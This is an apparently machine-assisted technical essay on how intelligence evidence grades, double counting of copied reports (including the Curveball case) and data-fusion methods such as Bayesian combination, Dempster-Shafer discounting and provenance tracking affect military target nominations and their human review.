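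Even when every item is graded correctly, a repeated report can look like independent confirmation. A partner service with a good record earns a B, and its report fits what the staff know, so B3 is a correct grade for item 5. It would not get a 1, "confirmed", because that requires certainty about a separate origin. But the reviewer sees a C3 and a B3 for the same claim, as if they came from two independent sources. Item 5 even looks more reliable than item 1, the report it repeats, because its letter grades the partner service and not the informant. If an officer then raised item 1 from a 3 to a 2 because another service had reported the same thing, he would be using the report to confirm itself.

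### Curveball

The best-known example of such a mistake is that of an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's 2005 report on US intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, describes how his claims became the main support for a judgment that Iraq had biological weapons. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the Defense Intelligence Agency's human-intelligence service, which sent out almost 100 reports from him about mobile biological weapons plants between January 2000 and September 2001. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and attributed its judgment about the mobile plants to multiple sources.

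Analysts thought three other people had corroborated Curveball, with one report each. One, an asylum seeker, withdrew his account in October 2003. Months before the estimate appeared, the CIA and a foreign service had judged another, a man associated with an Iraqi exile group, to be a fabricator. The third man's report came through a foreign service that refused to identify him. The Commission did not find that these men had copied Curveball, but their reports would not have been useful just because they were independent. A fabricator who tells an agency what it expects to hear would say the same thing whether or not it was true, so his report has a likelihood ratio of about one.

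The CIA's main analyst on the subject defended Curveball partly because other reporting matched his. A colleague objected that the match showed only that he had been to the place he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. The phone in the invented nomination has the same weakness.

Some of the apparent confirmation came from Curveball himself. After US-led forces found two trailers in Iraq in 2003, he identified parts in photographs that he said resembled those he had described. A CIA assessment in May 2003 presented the trailers as evidence of a hidden biological weapons programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

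According to *Case Study*, analysts usually could not tell whether a series of CIA human-source reports came from one person or several. In early 2001, CIA messages relayed the foreign service's complaint that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him, but analysts at other agencies did not receive these messages. The Commission noted that daily briefings on one topic give an impression of growing confirmation, even if every item comes from the same source.

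The Defense Intelligence Agency's human-intelligence service issued a notice in May 2002 warning about the fabricator, but did not recall his report or link the notice to it electronically. Analysts therefore had to remember the notice and recognise which report it concerned. They began using the report again in July, and it contributed to the October estimate and to Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. An official who knew about the notice attended the meetings that checked the speech, but did not know that the information came from the fabricator.

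Warnings about Curveball also became weaker as they moved up the CIA. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the agency that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of his reporting. A CIA division chief said that in the autumn a representative of the service handling Curveball had called the source crazy and possibly a fabricator. In December, CIA officers argued over his reliability, and the memorandum that followed played down the doubts. The agency's director, George Tenet, and his deputy, John McLaughlin, disputed that the division chief had warned them personally. The Commission could not establish exactly what each had heard, but found that the criticism became milder when officers wrote it down and passed it to their superiors. Nobody told Powell about the doubts. The later ICD 206 rule that analysts mark substantial changes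 to a descriptor is a partial remedy.

Better records might not have changed the analysts' minds. The CIA's biological weapons analysts knew about many of the warnings and still believed Curveball. When satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took, they set the problem aside and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. The Commission put most of the blame on strong assumptions about Iraq. A visible count of sources would have most helped readers outside that group, who could have seen that the judgment depended on one man whom US officers could not question.

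The error also affected judgements about chemical weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little of a chemical programme, until Curveball's reports on biological weapons pushed them the other way. Software can spread errors in the same way if it uses one fused result as an input to another. An attacker's false report about one building could raise the score of that building, then of the unit's supposed network, and then of every other building linked to the network.

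### Double counting in tracking networks

Engineers who design tracking networks call the same fault data incest, or double counting. In *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the open-source tracking library Stone Soup, a central computer receives data from two sources that draw on two sensors. A triangle in the network lets data from one sensor arrive by more than one route, so the computer gives that sensor too much weight and its estimate becomes overconfident.

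Counting repeated reports as independent makes a position estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose an intercept locates a phone with a standard error of 100 metres. Averaging four independent measurements would halve the error to 50 metres, and averaging 16 would cut it to 25. If a network delivers the same measurement 16 times and the software treats each arrival as new, it will also calculate an error of 25 metres. The estimate is no more accurate, but it now appears precise enough to pick out one building on the block. An aircraft can also receive its own estimate back from another aircraft and treat it as confirmation. Low-capacity data links make this more likely because they may not have room to include the origin of each item.

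If the network's structure is known, software can subtract information it has already counted. *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) gives an example with five nodes, which are points that produce or combine estimates. Nodes 3 and 4 each use the estimates from nodes 1 and 2, and node 5 combines the results from nodes 3 and 4. If every node contributes one unit of information, nodes 3 and 4 each hold three units, and adding them gives six. This counts the estimates from nodes 1 and 2 twice, so node 5 subtracts them once, leaving four units. But if node 2 has no direct link to node 5, node 5 lacks the estimate it needs to subtract, and exact removal is impossible.

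This can happen even in a small network. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) gives an example with two participants in which one participant's first estimate reaches their own fourth estimate by several paths. The paper's algorithm removes the repetition completely in that example, but not in another. In simulations in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013), estimates were more accurate with the correction than without it, which suggests that it is worthwhile where it is possible.

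### Combining estimates when their origins are unknown

In large networks, it is often impractical to work out how all the estimates depend on each other (*Low-Dimensional Topology of Information Fusion*, 2014). A method called covariance intersection doesn't require this information. Jeffrey Uhlmann published a paper on the problem in 1996, and *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) covers a version of the method for errors that are partly independent.

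For two estimates of one quantity, with variances A and B (the squares of their standard errors), the ordinary formula for independent estimates adds their precisions, so the combined variance C satisfies 1/C = 1/A + 1/B. Covariance intersection uses weights that add up to one:

1/C = w/A + (1 − w)/B

The software chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1, that minimises the combined uncertainty. If both estimates have a standard error of 100 metres, the combined standard error is 100 metres for any w, so repeated copies of the same estimate do not reduce the uncertainty.

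The method can still benefit from sensors with different strengths. Suppose one sensor locates a vehicle to within 10 metres east to west but only 100 metres north to south, and a second does the reverse. If their errors were independent, combining them would give about 10 metres in each direction. Covariance intersection, with w at one half, gives about 14 metres, which is a little worse than necessary if the sensors are independent but far better than either sensor alone. However the errors are related, the combined uncertainty will not be too small, provided that neither sensor understates its own uncertainty, for example by reporting 10 metres when its error is 50.

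The same idea works for probabilities if the software gives each likelihood ratio a weight and the weights add up to one. With equal weights, the human source's report and the partner's copy combine to a ratio of four, and the probability stays at 31%. But an independent second informant would also leave it at 31%, when it should rise to 64%.

Copied reports can still outweigh contrary evidence. Suppose a visitor reports seeing only families in the building, and this report is four times more likely if the building is not a command post. With the copy removed, his report and the human source's cancel out, and the probability returns to 10%. Ordinary multiplication with the copy included gives 31%. Weighting all three reports equally gives 15%, because two of the three weights still belong to the same informant. A cautious formula therefore makes sense when the dependence between reports is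 unknown, but recording where each item came from is better.

### What a record needs

Software can catch repetition if the record contains the following information about each evidence item.

| Information in the record | Repetition it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The identifier of the original report, kept through every retransmission | A copy with a new serial number |
| A coded tag for each human source, the same on all his reports | Many reports from one person |
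| How the source learned the information, including any go-between | Two informants who both heard it from one shopkeeper |
| The items behind each database entry or fused result | An entry that somebody created from a report already in the record |
| The program version, training images and map data behind a detection or position | Sensors that are likely to make the same mistakes |
| Links from each recall notice to the report and everything derived from it | A fabricated report that is still in use |

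The program can trace each item back to its origins and group items that share an origin. An output's lineage is the record of the inputs and processing steps behind it. Every transfer has to preserve it, because if one system strips it out, the next receives an apparently new item. An ordinary citation of the partner's report is not enough, because it would leave out the human source behind the report.

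The record can only indicate that two detection programs' errors may coincide. To find out how often they do, engineers would have to run both programs on the same images and count the cases where both are wrong.

When the origin of a report is missing, shared mistakes are a useful clue that it repeats another report. Two independent reports might both give a building's correct address, but they are unlikely to misspell the street in the same way or place the entrance on the same wrong side. Software could search for such matches and for identical wording, but translation and paraphrase would hide many copies. Two honest informants might also make the same mistake because they used the same faulty map.

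A partner may withhold a report's origin to protect an informant. *Case Study* reports that foreign services, fearing leaks, refused to identify the source behind one of Curveball's apparent corroborators and the source that supposedly supported a report of an Iraqi uranium deal with Niger. The Niger reports were based on forged documents. One document referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday, so a reader with the original could have found the error by checking the date.

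Even a small chance of copying takes away much of the value of a second report. Suppose that, before the partner's report arrived, there was a one-in-five chance that the partner would pass on whatever the human source reported, and that otherwise it would use an equally good informant of its own. The two reports together then give a probability of 45%, compared with 64% for independent reports. If the chance of copying was one in two, they give 36%. The probability falls steeply because a partner that only repeats the source will always agree with it, while a separate informant often would not. Ignoring item 5 is therefore close to correct unless the reviewer has good reason to think that the partner has its own source.

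Without naming anyone, the partner could state whether its report depends on information from other services. But it might not know this if a third service passed the report along without its history. And if two informants both repeat the shopkeeper's story without saying so, each service can truthfully state that it has its own source, and software will count the story twice.

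## What automated fusion does to graded evidence

Even when the record shows that the partner service's report is a copy, software still has to combine the other four items of the invented nomination into one result. It must convert a C3 report, a B2 intercept, a detector score and an undated entry into the same kind of number, and nobody can recover the items from the final number. Engineers can use the grades in the calculation, display them unchanged beside the result, or both, but a reviewer can check the nomination only if he can see the grades.

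### The same score from different evidence

Bayesian combination starts with a prior, the probability that a claim is true before any evidence arrives, and updates it with the likelihood ratio of each item. The calculation is easiest in odds, which the software multiplies by each ratio. The earlier prior of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9, and two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, raise them to 16 to 9, or a probability of 64%.

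A single item with a ratio of 16 also produces odds of 16 to 9. Suppose one building is supported by a very good intercept and another by two fair informants, and both score 64%. Then somebody discovers that the phone in the intercept belonged to a different person, and that one of the informants made up his story.

| | One strong item | Two fair items |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratios | 16 | 4 and 4 |
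| Probability | 64% | 64% |
| Probability after removing one item | 10% | 31% |

The score of 64% contains no trace of this difference, so it cannot replace the evidence record.

Although the two buildings have the same probability of being command posts, the evidence behind that probability matters to the reviewer, because part of his job is to find out whether the ratios are right. For the first building he would check whose phone it was, and for the second he would ask whether the two informants heard the story from the same person. He can often ask for another drone pass before deciding. The probability alone would be enough if he had to decide at once and every ratio were right.

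Bayesian software can account for a doubtful source by moving the source's likelihood ratio closer to 1. If there is a 50% chance that the informant has no access and names 13 in every 100 buildings at random, his likelihood ratio drops from 4 to about 2.3, and his report raises the probability from 10% to 20% instead of 31%.

### Weight that stays uncommitted

A Bayesian calculation has to divide all the probability among the possibilities, so an analyst who knows nothing about a building and one with strong evidence on both sides may each enter 50%. Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in 1976, can distinguish the two cases by leaving some weight uncommitted.

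*A Distance-Based Decision in the Credal Level* (2015) sets out the standard definitions. The calculation starts with a complete list of hypotheses, only one of which can be true. For each evidence item, it divides a total weight of one among single hypotheses and sets of hypotheses. Weight on the set "command post or depot" supports the pair without favouring either, and weight on the whole list is uncommitted. The belief in a hypothesis is the weight on that hypothesis alone. Its plausibility is the total weight on every set that includes it.

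Belief and plausibility can be far apart. *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015) gives an example in which an object is friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown. The belief that it is hostile is 0.02 and the plausibility is 0.26, because two thirds of the weight lies on sets with more than one member. To reach a decision, software commonly converts the weights into "pignistic" probabilities by splitting the weight on each set equally among its members. In this example, the resulting probability of "hostile" is about 10%. A reviewer who saw only that figure could not tell that the evidence allowed anything from 2% to 26%.

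Keeping several possibilities open matters most when targets look alike. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* simulates identifying a target from the radar and radio signals it emits, using a database of 135 candidates. Three in ten reported signals belong to something else, and the true target differs from one other candidate by a single emitter. By the paper's standard, a good result ranks the true target first and keeps the similar candidate as a possible answer, which a screen showing only one label would leave out.

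Dempster's rule combines two items of evidence by multiplying each weight from one by each weight from the other and assigning each product to the hypotheses that both weights allow. If two independent items each put 0.8 on "command post" and leave 0.2 uncommitted, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 stays uncommitted and the belief in "command post" is 0.96. When two weights support incompatible hypotheses, such as "command post" and "flats", the rule discards their product and scales up the rest so that the total is one again.

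Discarding the conflict between sources can produce absurd results. Suppose one source puts 0.99 on "command post" and 0.01 on "ammunition depot", while another puts 0.99 on "flats" and 0.01 on "ammunition depot". The depot is the only hypothesis that both allow, so it receives all the weight, although both sources thought it very unlikely. Lotfi Zadeh raised this objection with a medical example. Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that the inputs are at fault, since each source ruled out the other's preferred answer, and that Bayesian multiplication of the same figures also gives 100% to the depot. Either way, a reviewer who saw only "ammunition depot, 100%" would not know that the two sources disagreed.

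### Discounting by source reliability

Discounting reduces the weight of an item according to the reliability of its source. In Shafer's method, an analyst gives the source a reliability r between 0 and 1, multiplies each committed weight by r, and adds what is left over to the uncommitted weight. For a set of hypotheses A and the whole list Θ, the new weights are:

m′(A) = r × m(A), for every A other than Θ

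m′(Θ) = r × m(Θ) + (1 − r)

Suppose the software treats the detector score of 0.87 in the invented nomination as a weight of 0.87 on "launcher", with 0.13 uncommitted. If the detector's reliability is 0.7, discounting reduces the weight on "launcher" to 0.7 × 0.87 = 0.609 and raises the uncommitted weight to 0.7 × 0.13 + 0.3 = 0.391. The weight against "launcher" stays at zero, because doubt about the detector is not evidence that the object is something else.

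If engineers instead read the missing 0.13 as evidence for some other vehicle, discounting leaves 0.091 on "other vehicle" and 0.3 uncommitted. The detector's output does not show which reading is right, so someone has to choose, and the record should include that choice.

Discounting also softens the disagreement over the depot enough to restore a sensible answer, even if each source has only a one-in-ten chance of being worthless. With both reliabilities at 0.9, "command post" and "flats" each get about 0.47, the depot gets 0.01, and 0.05 stays uncommitted.

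The combined belief depends heavily on whether the software discounts reports for reliability before or after combining them. If two informants' reports each put 0.8 on "command post" and the reliability is 0.5, discounting first reduces each weight to 0.4, and the combined belief is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. Combining first gives 0.96, which discounting reduces to 0.48. The answer should be 0.64 if each informant independently has an even chance of being worthless, but 0.48 if both reports passed through one interpreter who may have invented them, since they are then good or bad together. The same two reports can therefore fall on either side of a threshold of 0.5. A reviewer cannot judge which order was correct unless the record shows what the reliability figure applied to.

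A single figure for reliability may also be too crude. *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017) cites Thierry Denœux's work on contextual discounting, in which a source's reliability depends on what the object really is. For example, an informant may recognise every military headquarters he sees but often mistake municipal offices for headquarters.

### Turning grades into numbers

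Discounting requires a number, but the Admiralty code grades source reliability with a letter. These letters form an ordinal scale, so B is better than C and C is better than D, but nothing in the definitions makes the two steps equal.

Suppose software ranks buildings by converting each source's reliability letter to a number and adding the numbers. One building has a B source and a D source, and another has two C sources. The table compares their totals under three conversions, the second of which uses the average probabilities that Samet's officers gave to the letters.

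| Conversion | B | C | D | B and D | C and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Samet's averages | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Invented, with a bigger gap between B and C | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

The two buildings tie under the first conversion, the second building ranks higher under the second conversion, and the first building ranks higher under the third. All three conversions preserve the order of the letter grades. The ranking on the reviewer's screen would therefore depend on a table that an engineer chose, perhaps years earlier.

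Asking officers for the right values does not settle the matter, because their answers vary widely. Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, collects earlier studies in which officers assigned probabilities to the words of the credibility scale. In one study, answers for "possible" averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.80. Answers for "probable" had a lower average, 0.51, and ranged from 0.10 to 0.99. "Improbable" averaged 0.17, but at least one officer put it at 0.70.

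An average probability would also be the wrong quantity for Shafer's formula. Samet's 0.57 for a C is the chance that a report is true, whereas Shafer's r is the chance that the source is reliable. An unreliable source can still be right by chance, so the probability that a report is true equals r + (1 − r) × prior. A probability of 0.57 corresponds to an r of about 0.52 if the prior is 10%, but only 0.14 if the prior is 50%. Software that used 0.57 as r would overstate the source's reliability in both cases, especially the second.

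F and 6 are not ranked with the other grades, so software that converts F to zero discards every new source, including one who has just come out of the building. Icard reports that when professionals gave probabilities to the grades, F and 6 fell between the favourable grades (A to C, 1 to 3) and the unfavourable ones. A middle value is closer to what F means than zero, but it still treats an unknown source like one with a mixed record. It would be better to leave the item out of the calculation and show it to the reviewer with its F, or to run the calculation twice, with a low and a high value, and display both results.

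The definitions of the digits also vary. In the wording that Icard reproduces, a 4 means that a report is possible but there is no other information on the subject. Under NATO's 2003 definitions, such a report gets a 6, and a 4 means that the report conflicts with what the staff know. A program that converts every 4 to the same low number would mark down a good first report on a subject just because its grader used the wording Icard reproduces.

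The credibility digit also reflects other evidence. An officer with two independent reports that agree may give each a better digit because of the other. If software then assigns each report a likelihood ratio of 8 instead of 4 and multiplies the two ratios, it counts the agreement twice. From a prior of 10%, it arrives at 88% when the correct figure is 64%. A safer design would use only the letter in the calculation and show the digit to the reviewer.

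### Formal models of the NATO scales

Several researchers have tried to replace the verbal definitions with exact ones. *A Semantic-Based Model to Assess Information for Intelligence* (Besombes, Cholvy and Dragos, 2012) describes earlier models by Laurence Cholvy and Vincent Nimier, who found three ideas in NATO's wording: how many independent sources support an item, how reliable they are, and whether items conflict. One model fuses reports by a weighted sum, like a majority vote in which reliable sources have more votes. These methods need every report in a logical language so that a program can compute the conflict between two of them, which is impractical for an informant's written account.

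Besombes and colleagues therefore leave the comparison to people. An operator gives each source a reliability between 0 and 1, and a new report starts with its source's value. Software finds existing reports with similar content, and the operator rates how strongly each one confirms or contradicts the new one, from −1 to +1. Confirmation need not work in both directions, since rain last night implies a wet road but a wet road does not imply rain. *Information evaluation in fusion using information correlation*, by Besombes, Nimier and Cholvy, also defines evaluation by such correlations.

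To update a report's value, the formula multiplies each related report's value by its correlation, averages the results, and rescales that average to run from 0 to 1. Because it uses an average, the number of confirming reports has no effect. If a report agrees fully with others and all of them have a value of 0.6, its new value is 0.8, whether there are two reports or ten. This keeps copied reports from inflating the result, but it also gives no credit for independent confirmation. The rise from 0.6 to 0.8 comes partly from the rescaling, so the values before and after the update are not directly comparable.

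For a target reviewer, the best feature of the design is that it outputs the original reports with a value attached to each. *An Extension of STANAG2022 for Information Scoring* adds the source's proficiency and the likelihood of the information to NATO's two dimensions, but then combines all four into a single score. The added dimensions are useful, but a reviewer would learn more from the four separate ratings than from the score.

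*Relevance and Truthfulness in Information Correction and Fusion* (Pichon, Dubois and Denœux, 2012) separates two ways in which a source can fail. An irrelevant source has no useful knowledge of the question, so its report should have no effect. An untruthful source knows the answer and reports the opposite, so a reader certain of this should believe the opposite of what it reports. Suppose the human source has a 0.7 chance of being relevant and, if so, a 0.9 chance of being truthful. His report then puts 0.63 on "command post" and 0.07 on "not a command post", and leaves 0.30 uncommitted. Shafer's discounting is the special case in which the source is assumed to be truthful. The Admiralty code has no place for suspected deception, and this distinction would provide one, although a lying source may say something unrelated to the truth instead of its exact opposite.

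Icard's own proposal builds on the finding that officers weigh the number more heavily than the letter. His logic ranks possible situations by how plausible an officer finds them, derives a message's credibility from that ranking and the available evidence, and then adjusts the result for the source's reliability. When the scores are grouped into three levels for each dimension, they reproduce his ordering of message types, from a true statement by an honest source down to a false one by a liar. That ordering places an honest mistake above a lie that happens to be true. This is a reasonable way to choose whom to question again, but a reviewer would prefer the true statement regardless of its source.

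Officers' habits may not be a good foundation. Kelly and colleagues' later experiments found much weaker signs that readers favour the number, and even a consistent habit might be a bias that a formal system should correct. The main alternative, subjective logic, represents an opinion by degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and uses discounting to combine the two grades. Icard criticises it for requiring the same disputed numbers and for adjusting reliability by credibility, when officers do the opposite.

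Engineers still use belief functions to identify targets, as the title of *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) suggests. A formal model can guarantee that the same grades always produce the same output, but it cannot make the original grades accurate.

### NATO's process for combining identification data

NATO's standard for identifying objects from sensor data, *STANAG 4162* (2009, since replaced by a later edition), uses measured or estimated error rates in place of letter grades. Its Identification Data Combining Process combines the evidence by Bayesian methods. The fullest public accounts come from engineers who built such systems. *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* (Stroscher and Schneider, 2000) describes a prototype for a German air surveillance centre, and *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for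 Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) explains how Airbus extended the process to ships and ground targets.

The process keeps a table for each type of source, the source probability matrix, which gives the probability of each possible output given the object's true type. An output such as "no reply to the transponder signal" selects one row of the table, called a likelihood vector. A second table translates the vector into the categories that commanders need, such as own, non-aligned and enemy forces.

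An invented example shows the steps for an aircraft that does not reply. A working friendly transponder fails to reply 5% of the time, and an aircraft without one gives no reply 98% of the time. If 90% of a commander's own aircraft have a working friendly transponder and no other aircraft do, the chance of no reply is 14% for his own aircraft and 98% for the others.

The process multiplies the vectors from all sources, then applies the "force mix ratio", the prior for the area. If 60% of the aircraft there are the commander's own, 30% are non-aligned and 10% are enemy, a silent aircraft is 18% likely to be his own, 62% likely to be non-aligned and 21% likely to be an enemy.

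The software recommends the decision with the lowest expected loss, which may not match the most likely category. It calculates this from a loss table, which assigns a number to the military harm of each wrong decision. Suppose that calling the aircraft hostile carries a loss of 100 if it is the commander's own and 80 if it is non-aligned, while calling it neutral carries a loss of 10 if it is his own and 50 if it is an enemy. The expected losses are 67 for "hostile" and 12 for "neutral", so the software recommends "neutral". If the alert state changes and the loss for a missed enemy rises to 400, the expected loss for "neutral" rises to 84, and the software recommends "hostile".

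The evidence is the same in both cases, and the probability of an enemy is still 21%. Bodenmüller confirms that the process uses separate loss tables for peace, for tension, and for an object that enters a self-defence zone. That makes sense for a crew under threat. But a reviewer who takes "hostile" as a statement about the evidence would be badly wrong, and could not tell this from the label alone.

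Each row of a source probability matrix resembles an Admiralty letter in that both summarise how a source usually performs, but the matrix is more informative because it separates the kinds of error. The human source who reports 40% of command posts and 10% of other buildings would supply two entries in the matrix, whereas a grade of C combines them into one impression. The process can also use different matrices for the same source, depending on how well a signal matches a track. But few informants have reported often enough for anyone to fill in a matrix. Bodenmüller's examples are all sensors and transponders, although Stroscher and Schneider include intelligence among the possible inputs.

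The matrix handles deception no better than the letters do. Bodenmüller warns that ships can easily falsify the identity they broadcast by radio. His system may infer a ship's allegiance from a three-digit country code in that broadcast, so an "enemy" label could depend partly on where the ship is registered. Unless designers allow for forgery in the tables, a false broadcast has the same weight as a true one.

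The process handles exchanges between headquarters better. Bodenmüller notes that NATO's tactical data links, such as Link 16, send only the final identification, so the receiving unit cannot assess its basis. He prefers to exchange the likelihood vectors, which contain the source's output and its error rates but no conclusion about allegiance. Stroscher and Schneider also chose to exchange data at this level, to keep control of the sources and avoid losing information.

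This only partly protects the evidence. When several sensors of one type observe an object, the process multiplies their vectors together, and nobody can tell from the product alone whether there were two sensors or five. The multiplication also assumes that the sources' errors are independent, which is not true of repeated reports. The 2009 edition has a chapter on fusing dependent sources, so NATO evidently recognised the problem.

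Stroscher and Schneider found that imprecise priors caused no trouble when the sensors contributed useful information, but that conflicting outputs could cause trouble. They say the system reliably detects such conflicts and can show them to the operator "if desired". A targeting system should always show them. They also found that live data differed from what the sensors' specifications had led them to expect, and concluded that only long testing could set the parameters well. Both had helped develop the standard, so their test was not independent.

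### Calculating with grades and carrying them

All of these methods calculate with reliability. A system can also preserve the grade, keeping the C3, the name of the officer who assigned it and his reasons attached to the report through every step and showing them beside the result. A system that only calculates loses the grade in the process.

*Risk, Trust, and Bias* (2020), a study of decision support with biometric data, proposes applying the Admiralty code to machines and suggests that trust in a recommendation should rise or fall with the reliability of its sources and the credibility of their information. This helps an operator decide how far to rely on the machine. A target reviewer also needs to know which source lowered that trust, so the machine has to display the grades.

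Ordinary databases make it difficult to carry uncertainty along with the data. *Digitalizing Uncertain Information* (Partridge, Mitchell and Cola, 2025) explains that business software such as accounting systems deals with uncertainty before the data enters, so that everything inside counts as settled. An intelligence system cannot do this because uncertainty is part of its subject. If a targeting database has a field for "building use" but none for doubt, a clerk who types "command post" into it records the human source's hearsay as fact.

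Partridge and colleagues are designing an extension to the UK government's Information Exchange Standard that would store uncertain claims as data. Their test case is the claim that a woman called Anne may have been in Edinburgh on a certain Saturday. A second report places her in Brighton. The system should keep both as possible, without concluding that she was in two places, and should record whose claim each one is so that users know which to update when new information arrives.

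The US intelligence agencies' 2021 review of the origins of covid-19 shows why a record should keep track of who holds each judgment. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought, with low confidence, that natural exposure to an infected animal was the most likely cause. One agency judged a laboratory incident most likely, with moderate confidence, and analysts at three others could not choose between the two. A program could fuse these views into one percentage, but the president would no longer see that the agencies disagreed, or that the minority was more confident than the majority. Similarly, if a visitor reports families in a building and a human source's report contradicts this, the reviewer should see the conflict even if the two reports nearly cancel out in the score.

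The project is at an early stage, and the paper presents its results as a sketch. Existing software can do the most important part, which is to keep the grade in a separate field that later calculations cannot overwrite.

### Recording lineage

To carry grades through a calculation, software has to record lineage, and there are two well-developed models for this.

The database researchers Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen introduced the first, provenance semirings, in 2007. Each input gets a symbol, and each result gets a formula made from those symbols. The formula multiplies inputs that a result needs together and adds inputs that could replace each other. Suppose software nominates a building if a report or entry describes it as military and a phone or a launcher connects the unit to it. With x1 to x5 for the five items, the nomination's formula is:

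(x1 + x4 + x5) × (x2 + x3)

Item 5 repeats item 1, so the program can replace x5 with x1, which gives (2x1 + x4) × (x2 + x3). The 2 means that one report entered by two routes. If the collecting service withdraws the human source's report, the program sets x1 to zero. That leaves x4 × (x2 + x3), so the nomination now depends on the undated entry. If that entry also came from the human source, x4 becomes zero too, and the nomination should be removed. The analysts who kept using a fabricator's report in 2002 had no such link between the warning about it and everything that depended on it.

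The same formula can handle grades without converting them into numbers. If a result needs two items together, the program takes the worse letter, and if either would do, it takes the better one. A nomination that needs both the C3 report and the B2 intercept would get a C. This method uses only the order of the letters. However, independent confirmation never improves a grade, and the reviewer would have to see any F separately.

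The original model covers only rules without exceptions. A rule such as "nominate the building unless it is on the no-strike list" depends on something being absent, which sums and products of inputs cannot express. Later researchers have extended the model to cover such rules. Targeting software would need an extension of this kind, because the search that found no hospital is part of the evidence.

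The second model, PROV, is a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It describes a history in terms of entities (such as a video clip or a report), activities (things that happen to them) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). For item 3, the detection run is an activity that used a drone clip and generated the label "launcher vehicle", and the detection program is the agent. PROV can also record that one report derives from another, which would identify the partner's copy.

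PROV has no quality scale, so designers have to add the Admiralty grades. The best way is to make each grade a separate entity, dated and attributed to the officer who assigned it. If a later analyst changes C3 to B2, the record will hold both grades and both names.

PROV and semirings complement each other. A PROV record could show that the nomination derives from all five items without showing whether it would still hold if one were removed. The formula does show this, but it does not contain the date of the video or the name of the officer.

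### Where lineage breaks

Lineage is easiest to record when the software follows explicit rules. A trained fusion network combines all its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, so every output depends to some extent on every input. An accurate PROV record would list every feed for every nomination, which would not help a reviewer who has seven minutes.

Engineers can instead run the model again without one item and see how much the score changes. This works badly when items repeat each other. If the network has learned to ignore duplicates, removing either the human source's report or the partner's copy of it changes nothing, because the other is still there. A reviewer would conclude that neither mattered, although together they are the main support for the claim. The test has to remove all the items with a common origin at once, which requires the lineage that the test was supposed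 to replace. Without it, engineers would have to try every combination, which is feasible for five items (32 combinations) but impossible for 200.

Language models can keep their sources separate if a program first retrieves the documents and the model then writes an answer from them. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes such an assistant for identifying electronic equipment such as radars. In a mockup of its screen, the assistant answers an analyst's technical question with citations to a Brazilian Air Force manual. This is more useful than an unexplained score. But the manual describes what a type of radar looks like, so the citation supports the criteria, not the claim that a particular image meets them. The citation shows which passage the program retrieved, but the model may have misread it or relied on something from its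 training.

Thresholds remove evidence before any lineage exists. A detection program usually discards anything that scores below a set level, and processing systems often delete data that they flag as corrupted. If three independent sensors each produced a faint sign with a likelihood ratio of 2, together they would raise the probability from 10% to 47%, but if all three signs fall below the threshold, the record is empty. The loss can also be one-sided. If the program keeps the launcher at 0.87 but drops a detection of children at the entrance at 0.40, the record will mislead even though every item in it is genuine. Storing everything is impractical for a fleet of drones, but software could keep low-scoring detections near each nominated target and record how much footage it searched and at what threshold.

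Entity merging, in which software joins records it classifies as describing the same thing, can damage a record whose citations are all correct. Suppose the software merges the suspected command post with a barracks in the next street because the two addresses look alike. The merged record would contain the B2 reports on the barracks, so the reviewer would see well-sourced evidence of military use that is about a different building. If the software deletes the original records, analysts may be unable to separate them later, because the reports may give only the address that caused the confusion. The software should therefore store each merge separately, with the reason for it and the two original records, so that an analyst can undo it and recalculate every nomination that used the merged record.

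## Rating an algorithm as a source

Lineage can show the reviewer that a detection program produced item 3 of the invented nomination, but not how reliable that program is. The human source is graded C and the equipment that located the phone is graded B, while item 3 has a detector score of 0.87 and no letter grade. Engineers can measure a program's record far more precisely than officers can measure an informant's, but the result holds only for the conditions of the test, which a single letter would leave out.

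### Track records and error rates

The human source's C grade is based on four reports. Three held up, and nobody could check the fourth. A source who was right only 37% of the time would still get three out of three about one time in twenty. A test team, by contrast, can run a detector on 1,000 pictures of launchers and 1,000 pictures of other vehicles in an afternoon. If it marks 900 of the launchers, the team can be fairly sure that the detector would find between 88% and 92% of the launchers in similar pictures.

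The test also counts errors that an informant's record usually leaves out. Officers may learn that an informant's report was false, but they seldom learn about command posts he failed to report. A detector's record includes both its recall, the share of launchers it finds, and its false-positive rate, the share of other vehicles it wrongly marks as launchers.

Both figures depend on the threshold, the lowest score that counts as a detection. For example, a detector might find 90% of launchers and wrongly mark 5% of other vehicles at one threshold, but find 70% and wrongly mark 1% at a higher one. A unit that needs warning of rocket attacks would choose the lower threshold, because a missed launcher could kill its soldiers. False detections are the greater concern for a reviewer of target nominations. An AI ethics guide for the US intelligence agencies, which StratML reproduces, similarly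 tells staff to choose measures such as accuracy, precision and recall according to the risks that mission managers, analysts and users of the results have identified.

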